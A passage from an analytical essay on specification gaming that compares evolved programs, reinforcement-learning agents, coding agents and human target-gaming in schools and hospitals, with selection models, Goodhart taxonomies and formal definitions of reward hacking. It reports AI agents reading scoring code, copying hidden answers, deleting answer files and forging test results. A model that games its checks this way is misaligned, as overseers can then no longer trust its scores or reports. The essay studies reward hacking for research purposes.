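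Some of the improvement was real. In surveys of emergency patients, who had no target to meet, the share who said they had spent less than four hours in the emergency department rose from 69% to 77% in two years, though this was still well below the official 96%. The journalist Nicholas Timmins, whom LSE quotes in an account of Bevan's work, has "no doubt" that the approach worked in England by focusing managers on waiting times. Bevan and Hood are more cautious, and say that nobody knows how much of the gain was real or how much unmeasured care got worse as a result.

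### Paying for one task out of two

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 how a target can damage work it doesn't cover, even if nobody falsifies anything. In their model, an employee divides her effort among several tasks, and her employer can measure only some of them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a teacher puts effort $t_1$ into preparing students for a test and $t_2$ into everything else she teaches. The school pays a bonus $b$ for each unit of $t_1$. She chooses the two efforts to maximise

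$$b\,t_1 + 6(t_1+t_2) - \tfrac12\left(t_1^2+t_2^2+t_1t_2\right).$$

The first term is her bonus, the second is her satisfaction from teaching, and the third is how tired it makes her. The product $t_1t_2$ means that effort on one task makes the other more tiring. Suppose also that a unit of the other teaching is worth three times as much to the students as a unit of test preparation.

| Bonus | Test preparation | Other teaching | Value to students |
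|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 14 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

With the larger bonus, the teacher works harder overall and triples her test preparation, but her students are worse off. This result depends on the numbers chosen. If both kinds of teaching were equally valuable, the total would rise from 8 to 12 and the bonus would help, before counting its cost. If the tasks didn't compete for her energy, the product term would disappear and she would do the same amount of the other teaching whatever the bonus.

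Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an important task is hard to measure, paying a fixed salary can be better than rewarding the task that is easy to measure. This works in the example because the teacher likes teaching and does a fair amount of both kinds without a bonus.

The model fits the eye clinic well, since new patients and follow-ups competed for the same appointments. It fits the changed answers in Chicago less well, because a teacher who alters an answer sheet raises the score without doing any useful task, rather than doing too much of one and too little of another.

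### Proxy failure, from brains to markets

In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, Yohan John and colleagues argue that cases like these belong to a much larger family. In each case, they say, a regulator pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents according to a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for the goal. They call it proxy failure when the proxy diverges from the goal.

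They think regulators can rarely do without proxies. A regulator often can't observe the goal directly or foresee every consequence of an action, yet it still has to rank the options, which requires something like a single score. Pressure towards failure then arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy that don't serve the goal. Some of these ways will probably take less effort than honest ones, and the agents will tend to find them, whether by planning or by random variation.

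The argument does not require the competing agents to be people. Its most original example is addiction, where the agents are patterns of neural activity. The brain uses dopamine signals roughly as a proxy for the value of an action, and many addictive drugs raise those signals directly. The brain then strengthens the patterns linked to taking the drug, even though no part of it is trying to cheat.

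Market competition can limit this pressure because it acts on the regulator. A company that rewards its staff for meaningless numbers may go bankrupt, whereas a public institution can carry on for years. John and colleagues also concede that one step of the argument, that more complex systems are more prone to failure, still needs rigorous testing.

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with a set of commentaries. One objects that words such as "goal" and "agent" are misleading when they describe physiology or ecology, and that the article still lacks a fully general account of the phenomenon. In the article, John and colleagues defend such language as a convenient shorthand, and say that an agent need not be conscious or even active. That answers the charge that they attribute intentions to neurons. But the comparison in this report still faces a difficulty, because proxy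 failure is a wider category than specification gaming. Biologists attribute a goal to a peahen that chooses a mate by his tail, but nobody wrote a specification for her choice. A peacock with poor genes and a splendid tail therefore does not frustrate any designer's intention.

According to another commentary, the theory that pressure makes a proxy worse fits drug discovery very well, because researchers came to select molecules by how tightly they bind to a single protein and paid too little attention to their effects on whole organisms. But the commentary expresses doubt that the same pressure operates in other fields that study small parts of a system to understand the whole, and suggests that these fields may need a more general theory. This seems right to me as a warning about the label, because a measure can be poor from the start, without anyone or anything exploiting it.

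A third objection is that no single standard can definitively express ideals such as justice or safety, and that an official measure may serve purposes other than its stated one. The article allows for vague goals, and treats the goals of science or markets as social agreements that change over time. But a vaguer goal makes it harder to show that a proxy has moved away from it.

Mathematically, too, maximising a proxy risks harm but doesn't always cause it. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* considers a world with two good things, $x$ and $y$, whose true value is $x+y$. Limited resources keep $2^x+2^y$ to at most 20, and neither quantity can be negative. Maximising $x$ alone gives $x \approx 4.25$ and $y = 0$. For someone who started with 3 of each, the total falls from 6 to 4.25, but for someone who started with 2 of each, it rises from 4 to 4.25. Whether people end up worse off therefore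 depends on how much they had before. English waiting times had been bad for decades, which may be one reason a crude target could still do some good.

### What people bring to a target

A Chicago teacher who changed an answer knew that the test was supposed to measure what the student had learned. She also had her own reasons to want a higher score, such as protecting her school or sparing a child from repeating a year. Sims's towers had no such knowledge or reasons, and nothing in them favoured speed until he began selecting for it.

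This difference affects what kinds of gaming are possible. Soviet planners based each year's target on the previous year's output, so factory directors learned to exceed their targets only slightly. Bevan and Hood call this the ratchet effect, and cite evidence of it in the health service's cost targets in the 1990s. A director who holds back accepts a lower score this year because he expects an easier target next year. Selection based only on current scores would eliminate a creature that held back in this way.

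It also affects the remedies. Bevan and Hood recommend leaving some uncertainty about exactly what inspectors will measure and when, so that managers can't plan around it. Ofria similarly randomised the inputs in his test, and that helped too. But keeping the rule itself secret works only against someone who would otherwise have read it, and Sims's creatures couldn't read it. Holmström and Milgrom's fixed salary is even less useful for machines. A teacher on a flat wage still teaches, but a reinforcement-learning agent can't learn if it gets the same reward whatever it does.

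Gaming can also spread through something closer to selection. If a health service dismisses managers with poor figures and promotes those with good ones, managers who game their figures will become more common even if no individual changes their behaviour. Bevan and Hood suspect that individuals do change as well, as honest managers learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage.

The human cases therefore support part of the one-phenomenon reading. People, like programs, tend to game an imperfect measure when it has consequences, and in Chicago the gaming increased with the stakes. But the human cases don't show that the mechanism is the same, since a teacher's decision to cheat and the spread of a lucky mutation have little in common beyond the flawed measure.

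Language-model agents are harder to classify. They have no careers to protect, but they can read their instructions and their scorer. Most of the agents that Prasad and colleagues tested also usually showed some awareness that their shortcut was questionable. In that respect, a coding agent that copies a hidden answer is more like the Chicago teachers than like Sims's towers.

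## Where the flaw lies and how each optimizer finds it

A coding agent can read its rules, as a Chicago teacher can. It also learned from rewards, as the racing-boat agent did, and its score comes from tests, as GenProg's did. Because the cases overlap in these ways, it helps to compare them feature by feature.

| Case | Where the flaw lay | How the optimizer found the exploit | Did it represent the designer's intent? | Did the behaviour carry over to other tasks? | What stopped it |
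|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated creatures and Avida | Measure, simulator, or a regularity in the test data | Random mutation | No | Not tested | Changed measures and starting conditions, patched physics, tracking of lineages |
| GenProg | Weak tests and faulty test scripts | Random edits to existing code | No | No, each repair starts afresh | Repaired scripts and extra tests, after which it found no patches |
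| CoastRunners | Measure | Probably random steering, which reward then reinforced | No | Not tested | Nothing reported |
| Q*bert | A bug in the game, and its rules for points and lives | Random changes to parameters | No | Not tested | Nothing reported |
| Conciseness | Measure | Probably random choice of tokens, under GRPO | In part, since the model could answer the questions | Probably, to other easy questions | A stronger drift penalty; no ES run showed it |
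| Coding agents | Weak tests, and answers left within reach | Reading files, reasoning, or habits from training | Often | Partly, since reasoning training also raised gaming outside programming | Restricted access and stricter checks; instructions, unreliably |
| AlphaEvolve | Evaluator | A language model's proposals, followed by selection | In part, from the prompt | No, the model doesn't change | Stricter evaluators |
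| Schools and hospitals | Targets, and records that staff could alter | Planning and knowledge of the rules | Yes | Not measured | Retests exposed cheating in Chicago; England had no systematic audit |

The type of optimizer is a poor guide to where the flaw will be, because evolution alone has exploited flaws in all these places. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved set of lenses that outperformed earlier designs by a factor of two and met the formal specification, but one lens was over 20 metres thick. The flaw was in the measure, which didn't limit thickness. In a 1997 class competition at five-in-a-row on an infinite board, the flaw was in the opponents' programs. An evolved player won many games by opening with a move extremely far away, because the other programs enlarged their boards to include it, ran out of memory and crashed.

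Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune accidentally created a regularity in their data, as Ofria had with his unchanging test inputs. They wanted neural networks to learn during their lifetimes which foods were poisonous, so they changed the poisonous foods every generation. But they always alternated food and poison, and networks evolved that switched between eating and not eating regardless of the item. Presenting the items in random order solved the problem.

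How an exploit is found depends much more on the optimizer. An exploit can take over only if some candidate contains it and the optimizer then favours that candidate. We can call these two steps the supply and the spread of exploits.

### How an exploit spreads

Suppose that a share $x$ of a population uses an exploit and scores $f_e$, while the rest are honest and score $f_h$. If candidates leave copies in proportion to their scores, the exploit's share becomes $xf_e/\bar f$ and the honest share becomes $(1-x)f_h/\bar f$, where $\bar f$ is the average score. Dividing one by the other gives the new odds:

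$$\frac{x'}{1-x'} = \frac{f_e}{f_h}\cdot\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

Each round of selection multiplies the odds of the exploit by its relative fitness. If 0.1% of candidates have an exploit that doubles their fitness, the odds start at 1 to 999. Ten rounds multiply them by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, which brings the exploit's share to 50.6%. After ten more rounds it is 99.9%. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) notes that this has the same algebra as Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by how much better it predicts the evidence.

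A simple reward-driven learner does nearly the same thing. An exponential-weights update multiplies the probability of each action $a$ by $e^{\eta R(a)}$, where $R(a)$ is its reward and $\eta$ is the learning rate, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the exploit earns $\Delta R$ more than the honest action, each update multiplies its odds by

$$e^{\eta\,\Delta R}.$$

When $\eta\,\Delta R$ is about 0.69, the odds double each time and the exploit again passes half after ten rounds. *Multiplicative weights in monotropic games* (2014) likewise describes both methods as multiplying the weight of whatever has done well. The resemblance extends to some policy gradients. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) derives the exponential update from a "natural" policy gradient for a policy that stores a separate number for each action. This gradient measures the size of a step by how much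 the action probabilities change. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) cites a 1997 theorem by Börgers and Sarin that connects another simple learning rule to the standard equation for selection as the rule's steps become very small.

Selection in proportion to fitness depends on the ratio of the scores, while exponential weights depend on the difference. Suppose the exploit scores 2 and honest behaviour scores 1, and a designer adds 100 points to both. This doesn't affect exponential weights, but it lowers the exploit's relative fitness from 2 to about 1.01. Under proportional selection, the exploit then needs about 700 rounds to reach half the population instead of ten.

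Many evolutionary algorithms avoid this by selecting on rank. Sims, for example, kept the highest-scoring fifth of each generation. If every creature with an exploit is kept and passes it on, the exploit's share of the population can grow fivefold per generation, from 0.1% to 62.5% in four generations, even if those creatures score only slightly higher than the rest.

### How an exploit first appears

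If each candidate has a probability $p$ of containing an exploit, the chance that at least one of $N$ independent candidates contains it is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

A run of Sims's system with 300 creatures and 100 generations tests about 30,000 candidates. If a random mutation produces some exploit once in a million tries, the run has a 3% chance of producing it. AlphaEvolve's search for probes tried about 2,500 designs. If a language model wrote an exploit once in a thousand proposals, a search of that size would have a 92% chance of containing one. Both rates are invented, and the calculations treat candidates as independent. In practice, variants of the same parent resemble each other, so a search may contain fewer different ideas than its size suggests.

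How often an optimizer produces an exploit also depends on whether each step towards it raises the score by itself. If an exploit needs two particular mutations, each with a one-in-1,000 chance, both appear together about once in a million tries. If one of them already raises the score, selection spreads it, and the other then has a one-in-1,000 chance of appearing in each of many candidates. This is why Sims's towers were easy to evolve. A language model can write both changes at once, so it can produce the exploit even if neither change raises the score alone.

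Reading the scorer's code can raise $p$ far more than a larger population raises $N$. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent opens the checking program in 20% of its attempts and exploits what it finds half the time. Then $p$ is at least 10%, and ten attempts have at least a 65% chance of including an exploit. If $p$ were one in a million, reaching the same chance would take about a million attempts.

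Knowing about past exploits has a similar effect, because the agent can try one that worked elsewhere before being rewarded for it. Claude Opus 4.7 copied one teammate's tricks so often that a single attempt would usually be enough to produce the copying, so selecting among many attempts would add little.

A new exploit can still die out by chance. If each candidate with the exploit leaves a Poisson-distributed number of copies with a mean of two, a single such candidate has about an 80% chance of founding a lasting line of descendants. With a mean of 1.1, the chance is about 18%. An exploit that gives only a slight advantage may therefore have to appear several times before it spreads.

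Qiu and colleagues give two explanations for the conciseness result: GRPO's randomness at every token, which concerns supply, and ES's averaging over noisy copies, which concerns spread. They say they still need direct evidence for their broader hypothesis about how ES smooths out the rewards.

### Where ordinary training departs from the model

Much of reinforcement learning doesn't follow the exponential rule. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* notes that agents trained separately by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, don't automatically fit the paper's selection equation. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that the natural policy gradient gives the evolutionary equation exactly, whereas the ordinary policy gradient gives a "warped" version.

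The warping matters most for rare exploits. With two actions, the natural gradient raises the logarithm of the exploit's odds at the constant rate $\Delta R$. The ordinary gradient raises it at

$$2x(1-x)\,\Delta R,$$

which is close to zero when $x$ is small, because the learner rarely tries the exploit. At the same learning rate, an exploit that starts at 0.1% takes about 73 times as long to reach half. GRPO's rescaling of rewards within each group partly offsets this.

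The exponential model also predicts that if an exploit and a correct answer earn the same reward, their odds never change, because $\Delta R$ is zero. The exploit can displace only answers that the verifier rejects. In the GRPO runs from *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, just over half of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, and the exponential model predicts that this share would stay the same for each question. The overall share could drift somewhat as the language model learned to pass some questions more often than others, but by the end nearly all accepted answers were wrong.

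Ordinary gradients can push in that direction, since they tend to reinforce whichever of two equally rewarded answers is already more common. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* describes a related effect, which it calls hack bias. As hacks make up a larger share of the accepted answers, they contribute more to the next update.

Another reason is that a neural network uses the same parameters for every question. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied this with a tiny network, 64 multiplication problems and a verifier that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem. They varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer. If the verifier accepts "17" on one problem, for example, the reward makes the network more likely to answer "17" on other problems too, whereas a rejection makes that answer less likely.

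Under GRPO, the average share of hacks among accepted answers fell by 10 percentage points when each wrong answer worked on only one problem, and rose by 66 points when the same wrong answer worked on all of them. The verifier accepted the same number of wrong answers in both conditions. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network in a separate test, the number of problems on which the wrong answer worked no longer made a difference.

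Li and colleagues compared two ways of repairing a verifier, each of which removed the same number of wrong answers from the set it accepted. Removing a wrong answer that was accepted for every problem led to true accuracy 8 points higher than removing scattered errors at one learning rate, and 38 points higher at a larger one. But the network had only about 100,000 parameters, and the researchers had put the wrong answers into its earlier training, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to large language models.

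### An agent that chooses an exploit during a task

The model fails most completely when an agent finds and uses an exploit within a single task. Nothing copies the agent in proportion to its score, and its parameters don't change. It often gets no score until it has finished, so it has to predict that the exploit will pass, which neither selection nor an exponential update does.

In Roth and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol's exploit rate fell to zero when the prompt told it not to read the folder with the solution. The folder was still there, the solution in it would still have passed, and the order may even have made the folder easier to notice. Making an exploit easier to find without changing its reward should not reduce gaming, so the order worked by changing what the agent chose to do with an exploit it could find.

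The exploit rate of such an agent is better calculated as the chance that it notices an exploit multiplied by the chance that it then decides to use it. An agent that notices the folder in 80% of its runs and uses it in a quarter of those has an exploit rate of 20%, as does an agent that notices it in 20% of its runs and always uses it. An order not to use the folder could greatly affect the first agent's decisions, while hiding the folder better would help with both agents.

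Training may still have shaped those decisions earlier, through the kind of spread the model describes, as in Gui's account of leaky training tasks.

### Goodhart's law in four variants

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sort cases by how the link between a measure and a goal breaks. They describe regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants, and warn that these often occur together.

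The regressional variant comes from random error. The highest scorer is likely to be lucky as well as good, as with the best of AlphaEvolve's 2,500 probe designs. If true quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a design that scores 3.5 points above average is expected to be only 1.75 points better than average. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant's original post, points out that the highest scorer is still the best choice. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this isn't really Goodhart's law, because the measure is no worse at the top than it was before. This variant isn't much like specification gaming either, since a lucky design hasn't exploited anything.

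In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds in ordinary cases breaks down at extreme scores. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind is stronger than it was built for. The twitching swimmers and AlphaEvolve's irregular functions fit this well, because the calculation worked for ordinary motion in the first case and ordinary functions in the second. Krčah's towers also fit, since height probably did correlate with jumping among small creatures.

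*Goodhart Taxonomy* connects this variant with the number of candidates. Suppose a measure and a goal have a correlation of 0.8, and all candidates, plotted by their scores on the two, fall within a circle of radius 5 centred on zero. Candidates that score 3 on the measure average about 2.4 on the goal. As we sample more candidates and keep the one that scores highest on the measure, its scores on both rise at first. But a candidate that scores 4.9 on the measure can't exceed 1 on the goal, because it would then fall outside the circle. A larger search can therefore lower the goal score even if the correlation among ordinary candidates is real.

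Causal Goodhart involves raising the measure by a route that bypasses the goal. *Goodhart Taxonomy* says that it can't happen when someone only chooses between algorithms by their results on test inputs, because the choice doesn't affect how well an algorithm performs. That assumes the algorithms can't affect the test. One of GenProg's programs deleted the files with the right answers, so testing it changed every program's score.

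The adversarial variant requires an agent with goals of its own, such as a hospital manager who wants to keep her job. Manheim and Garrabrant would treat a teacher who changes test scores as a causal case if she sets the policy herself, but as an adversarial one if she works under someone else's. The Chicago teachers' case was therefore adversarial, although they did the same thing to the measure as a teacher in the causal case would. In a reply to *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, Manheim says that every failure involving several agents is also a kind of failure that a single agent can have. If so, the adversarial label refers to who caused the failure, and the other labels to how it happened.

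That makes some of the automated cases hard to classify. The program that deleted the answer files changed the measure directly, but it had no goals and nobody decided to delete anything. Coding agents are closer to the adversarial variant. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left that variant out of its results because its models weren't powerful enough to manipulate their measure actively. That is now a poor assumption, because agents have since read checking programs and forged the results those programs test for.

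### Distinctions that the variants miss

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* proposes a distinction that the four variants don't make, between a specification whose best solution is wrong and one whose best solution is right but which misleads the learner before it gets there. Circling was plausibly the best policy under the boat's reward, whereas the Lego arm that kept holding its brick could have received more reward by doing something else.

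The size of the errors matters too. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a measure equal to the goal plus a random error. If the error is normally distributed, Goodhart's law is very weak. If very large errors are common enough, and more common than very large values of the goal, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. The highest scores then come mostly from huge errors. Something similar happened in Q*bert, where games that triggered the bug scored far more than the others. A designer could find the score reliable in thousands of ordinary games and still be misled by the highest-scoring one.

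Most importantly for comparing optimizers, the variants describe the gap between the measure and the goal but reveal little about how the optimizer searches. The conciseness reward had the same flaw under GRPO and ES, so it falls in the same category for both, yet only GRPO produced nonsense. The categories also don't distinguish a blind mutation from an agent that reads the scorer.

### What the optimizers share

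An automated update that uses only scores can't distinguish an exploit from an honest solution with the same score. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves a version of this for reinforcement learning. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the complete training record looks the same whether all the accepted answers are right or some are hacks, so more data from the same verifier can't reveal the difference. The paper proposes auditing some of the accepted answers by other means. In a language-model experiment, a correction based on audits reduced hacks and raised accuracy.

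Selection on a fitness function has the same limitation, and so does a school system that looks only at test scores. Selection and simple reward-driven learning also both tend to multiply whatever scores well. But which exploits arise depends heavily on the information the optimizer has, how they spread depends on the details of the update, and an agent's own decision can override both.

Researchers could test separately how often an optimizer produces an exploit and how readily the exploit then spreads by starting different optimizers from a model that already has it. On the conciseness task, for example, they could take a model that answers "#" one time in ten and train it with GRPO and with ES, sampling tokens in both cases. If the "#" answers spread under both, ES had probably avoided them earlier because it rarely produced any. If they spread only under GRPO, the protection would come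 from the way ES updates the model.

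## Designer intent, and whether specification gaming is one kind of thing

The definition of specification gaming refers to what the designer wanted, so nobody can identify gaming from the behaviour and the score alone. For example, Chrabaszcz and colleagues were comparing algorithms by their scores, and by that standard the player that triggered the Q*bert bug was a success. Krakovna and colleagues write that when researchers use Atari games as a benchmark in this way, it doesn't matter whether the agent exploits a loophole. They even call such an exploit a good sign, because the algorithm has found a new way to reach its objective. But for someone who wants an agent that plays Q*bert the way its makers intended, the same moves are specification gaming.

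Hu and colleagues trained coding models on a vulnerable scorer, using prompts that asked for different things. One version told the model to exploit the scorer at every opportunity, saying this would help researchers find weaknesses. Another made passing the grading script the only goal and described the task as merely a guide. Two versions called the exploits undesirable, and one of those added that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use them. The same program, which stops the tests early and reports success, counts as gaming if the prompt forbids exploits but as following instructions if the prompt asks for them.

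Intent is also vague about anything the designer never imagined. Sims presumably never decided that his creatures mustn't travel by falling over. He would have ruled it out if asked, and the definition has to count that hypothetical answer as part of his intent.

A system can even change what people want. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system that nudges users towards destinations that are easier to reach. The users get what they want, partly because the system influenced their preferences. Krakovna and colleagues see no clear line between satisfying preferences and manipulating them.

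### An unplanned circuit that did its job

A solution can work in a way nobody intended without being specification gaming. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) describes a circuit he evolved on a real chip whose connections software can change. He wanted it to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally use a clock or timing components for this, but Thompson provided only 100 logic cells. Each cell reacts in a few nanoseconds, while the waves take about 100,000 times as long to complete a cycle.

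He scored each circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. After about 4,100 generations with a population of 50, evolution produced a circuit that switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts.

Thompson then fixed the outputs of as many cells as he could without affecting the circuit's behaviour, and found that only 32 cells mattered. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet fixing the output of one of them severely degraded the circuit. He suspects that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

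Thompson's evolved circuit isn't specification gaming, because he wanted a circuit that told the tones apart and he got one. He had deliberately left evolution free to use whatever the silicon could do. Bird and Layzell's evolved circuit also relied on unplanned physics, but they wanted an oscillator and got a radio receiver. AlphaGo's Move 37 broke a convention about where to play, and an AlphaGo developer quoted by Dharna and colleagues said players thought the operator might have made a mistake. But AlphaGo was scored on winning, which is what its designers wanted, so an odd move that helped it win couldn't be an exploit.

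A chip manufacturer might judge Thompson's circuit differently. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C in which it evolved, but became unreliable at 23.5°C and 43°C. When he loaded it into another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. If the aim had been a design for mass production, the circuit would have scored well without meeting that aim.

The experiment also produced a small exploit. A circuit that connects its input directly to its output is useless, but the measuring equipment gave slightly different readings for the two tones, so such circuits earned a low score instead of zero. When no circuit could yet do the task, this advantage was enough to trap the search, so Thompson calibrated the fitness function to give these circuits zero. The constants he used imply that the readings differed by about 0.7%. These circuits and the final circuit both benefited from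 physical details he hadn't planned to use, but only the final circuit did what he wanted.

### Comparing two reward functions

Some formal definitions try to avoid intent by comparing two reward functions. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a pair of reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A stand-in that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable despite omitting the kitchen, because it never ranks a set of clean rooms above one the owner prefers. A stand-in that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which together are worth twice as much to the owner.

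The definition is symmetric, so two reward functions that are hackable remain hackable if they swap roles. This would happen if the owner cared only about the attic and the robot earned points for all three rooms. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this is counter-intuitive. Their definition can be used to show that scoring points conflicts with completing levels in Q*bert, but somebody still has to decide which is the aim.

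Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability describes a pair of reward functions, not anything an agent has done. In CoastRunners, points and progress round the course would be a hackable pair even if every boat finished the race. Skalse and colleagues defined it this way because nobody can reliably predict which policies training will pass through. The definition suits their question about when optimization could go wrong, but it can't be used to count exploits.

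### Comparing behaviour with a reference policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider that definition too restrictive, because almost no realistic proxy would count as unhackable. They also want to exclude proxies that were never reasonable. For example, an agent trained on the negative of the true reward would do badly, but nobody would say it had hacked a proxy.

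They therefore compare the trained agent with a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving. A stand-in qualifies as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs if a policy $\pi$ optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy:

$$J(\pi,R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}},R),$$

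where $R$ is the true reward and $J$ is the average reward a policy earns. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this less strict than the definition by Skalse and colleagues.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition on five tasks, three of them from Pan and colleagues' work on flawed rewards. In the traffic task, higher average speed correlated with shorter commutes under the reference policy, so speed was a reasonable proxy. The correlation broke down when the trained cars blocked the ramp. In another task, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

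| Task | Reference policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |
| Language-model answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | Not tested |

The definition leads to a guarantee about policies that stay close to the reference. Let $r$ be the correlation, and let $G$ be the gain in proxy reward, measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. Let $\chi^2$ measure how much the new policy's situations and actions differ from those of the reference. Then the gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is at least

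$$\frac{G-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}.$$

With $r = 0.8$, $G = 1$ and $\chi^2 = 1$, true reward must rise by at least half a standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ is 4 instead, the bound falls to −0.25 standard deviations, so the policy could be worse than the reference. The result holds only if the new policy never enters a situation or takes an action that the reference policy never would. It doesn't depend on the method used to find the policy, so it would apply equally to evolution and reinforcement learning.

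However, the choice of reference policy matters a great deal. The definition matches ordinary judgement in only some of the earlier cases.

| Behaviour | Judged by the designer's intent | Judged against a reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| The boat circles the lagoon | Gaming | Hacking, if the reference is a typical human player |
| The Q*bert player triggers the bug | Gaming only if the aim is ordinary play | Hacking if the aim is to complete levels and the reference player completes more |
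| A patch deletes a working feature | Gaming | Hacking, if the reference is the original program |
| A patch handles only the tested inputs | Gaming | Not hacking if the program is otherwise no worse than before |
| A simulated creature falls over instead of walking | Gaming | Unclear, because the first random creatures may not walk at all |

This definition could classify similar failures differently just because one system started from a more capable state. A language model already behaves sensibly before its developers tune it, which provides an obvious reference policy, but artificial evolution often starts with nothing comparable. If none of the random creatures can walk, the falling creature can't be worse at walking than they are. The true reward also doesn't vary among the random creatures, so its correlation with speed isn't defined.

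### Who decides which reward is true?

Laidlaw and colleagues describe the true reward as underlying the designer's intent, so they don't claim to have eliminated intent. Their reference policy also depends on intent, because they argue that designers usually choose a reward with some typical range of behaviour in mind.

In the blood-glucose task, whether a policy counts as reward hacking can depend on which reward the researcher calls "true". Under Pan and colleagues' true reward, larger networks scored lower because they used more insulin, which cost more. In Laidlaw and colleagues' version, the true reward captures the patient's health and the proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin. A policy that spent heavily on insulin to keep the patient healthy could therefore count as reward hacking in Pan and colleagues' study and as a success in Laidlaw and colleagues'.

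In the language-model task, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large model of human preferences as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. They didn't train a language model directly on the larger one, because they found that enough optimization could hack it too. The "true" reward was therefore another specification, and they must have had some further idea of a good answer in order to judge that a model had hacked it.

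The formal definitions are still useful because they require researchers to write down the aim as a second measure, which other people can inspect and dispute. The held-out tests in program repair served much the same purpose. But the second measure can also be wrong, in which case people have to go back to what the designer wanted.

Specification gaming is a relationship between a behaviour, a score and somebody's aim, but that doesn't make the category arbitrary. A weed is a plant growing where someone doesn't want it, so the same plant can be a weed in one garden and not in another. Weeds still have enough in common, such as fast growth and plentiful seeds, for people to study them as a group.

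### What would make it a kind

Krakovna's 2018 list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, calls specification gaming a "somewhat vague category". Philosophers ask whether such categories are natural kinds, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes as real groupings in the world rather than arbitrary collections. A category is useful to science if we can learn what to expect of some members by studying others.

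Richard Boyd proposed that a kind can be a cluster of properties that usually occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Members of the kind needn't share every property. Many philosophers now apply the idea to all natural kinds, though Magnus argues in *NK≠HPC* that this popular version differs from Boyd's account.

The clearest examples of specification gaming share four properties: the score is high, the designer's aim is unmet, the behaviour surprises people, and the scores alone don't reveal the problem. These properties occur together partly because an update that depends only on scores favours whatever scores well. But they can also occur together for a different reason, when an agent reads its scoring code and decides to copy a hidden answer.

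Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, questions whether the cluster account should rely on mechanisms, and emphasises the stability of the cluster instead. On that view, the agent could still belong to the kind despite cheating for a different reason, if the properties reliably occur together.

Jerry Fodor offered another way to unite cases with different mechanisms. In philosophy of mind, multiple realizability is the claim that very different physical states can produce the same mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the example of pain, which might be a brain state in a mammal and an electronic state in a suitably programmed computer. Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974) extends the point to economics. Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good, is about monetary exchanges, which might involve strings of shells, dollar bills or signatures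 on cheques. These exchanges have nothing interesting in common physically, but Fodor argues that this doesn't affect whether the law is true.

If cases of specification gaming are alike, it is because in each one an optimizer searches for behaviour that scores well on an imperfect measure. A population of robots, a neural network or a hospital manager can each do that.

### The jade objection

In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, Kim (1992) objects that a category with very different members may not support induction. Jade turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose people had examined millions of pieces of jade and found them all green, then discovered that every piece was jadeite. They would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green and none about the color of nephrite, even though every observation had seemed to confirm that jade is green.

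Otherwise evidence would be too easy to get. A zoologist who had seen many black ravens could define a "ravenswan" as anything that is either a raven or a swan. Every black raven would then be a black ravenswan. If these sightings confirmed that all ravenswans are black, they would also confirm that all swans are black, even though the zoologist had never seen a swan.

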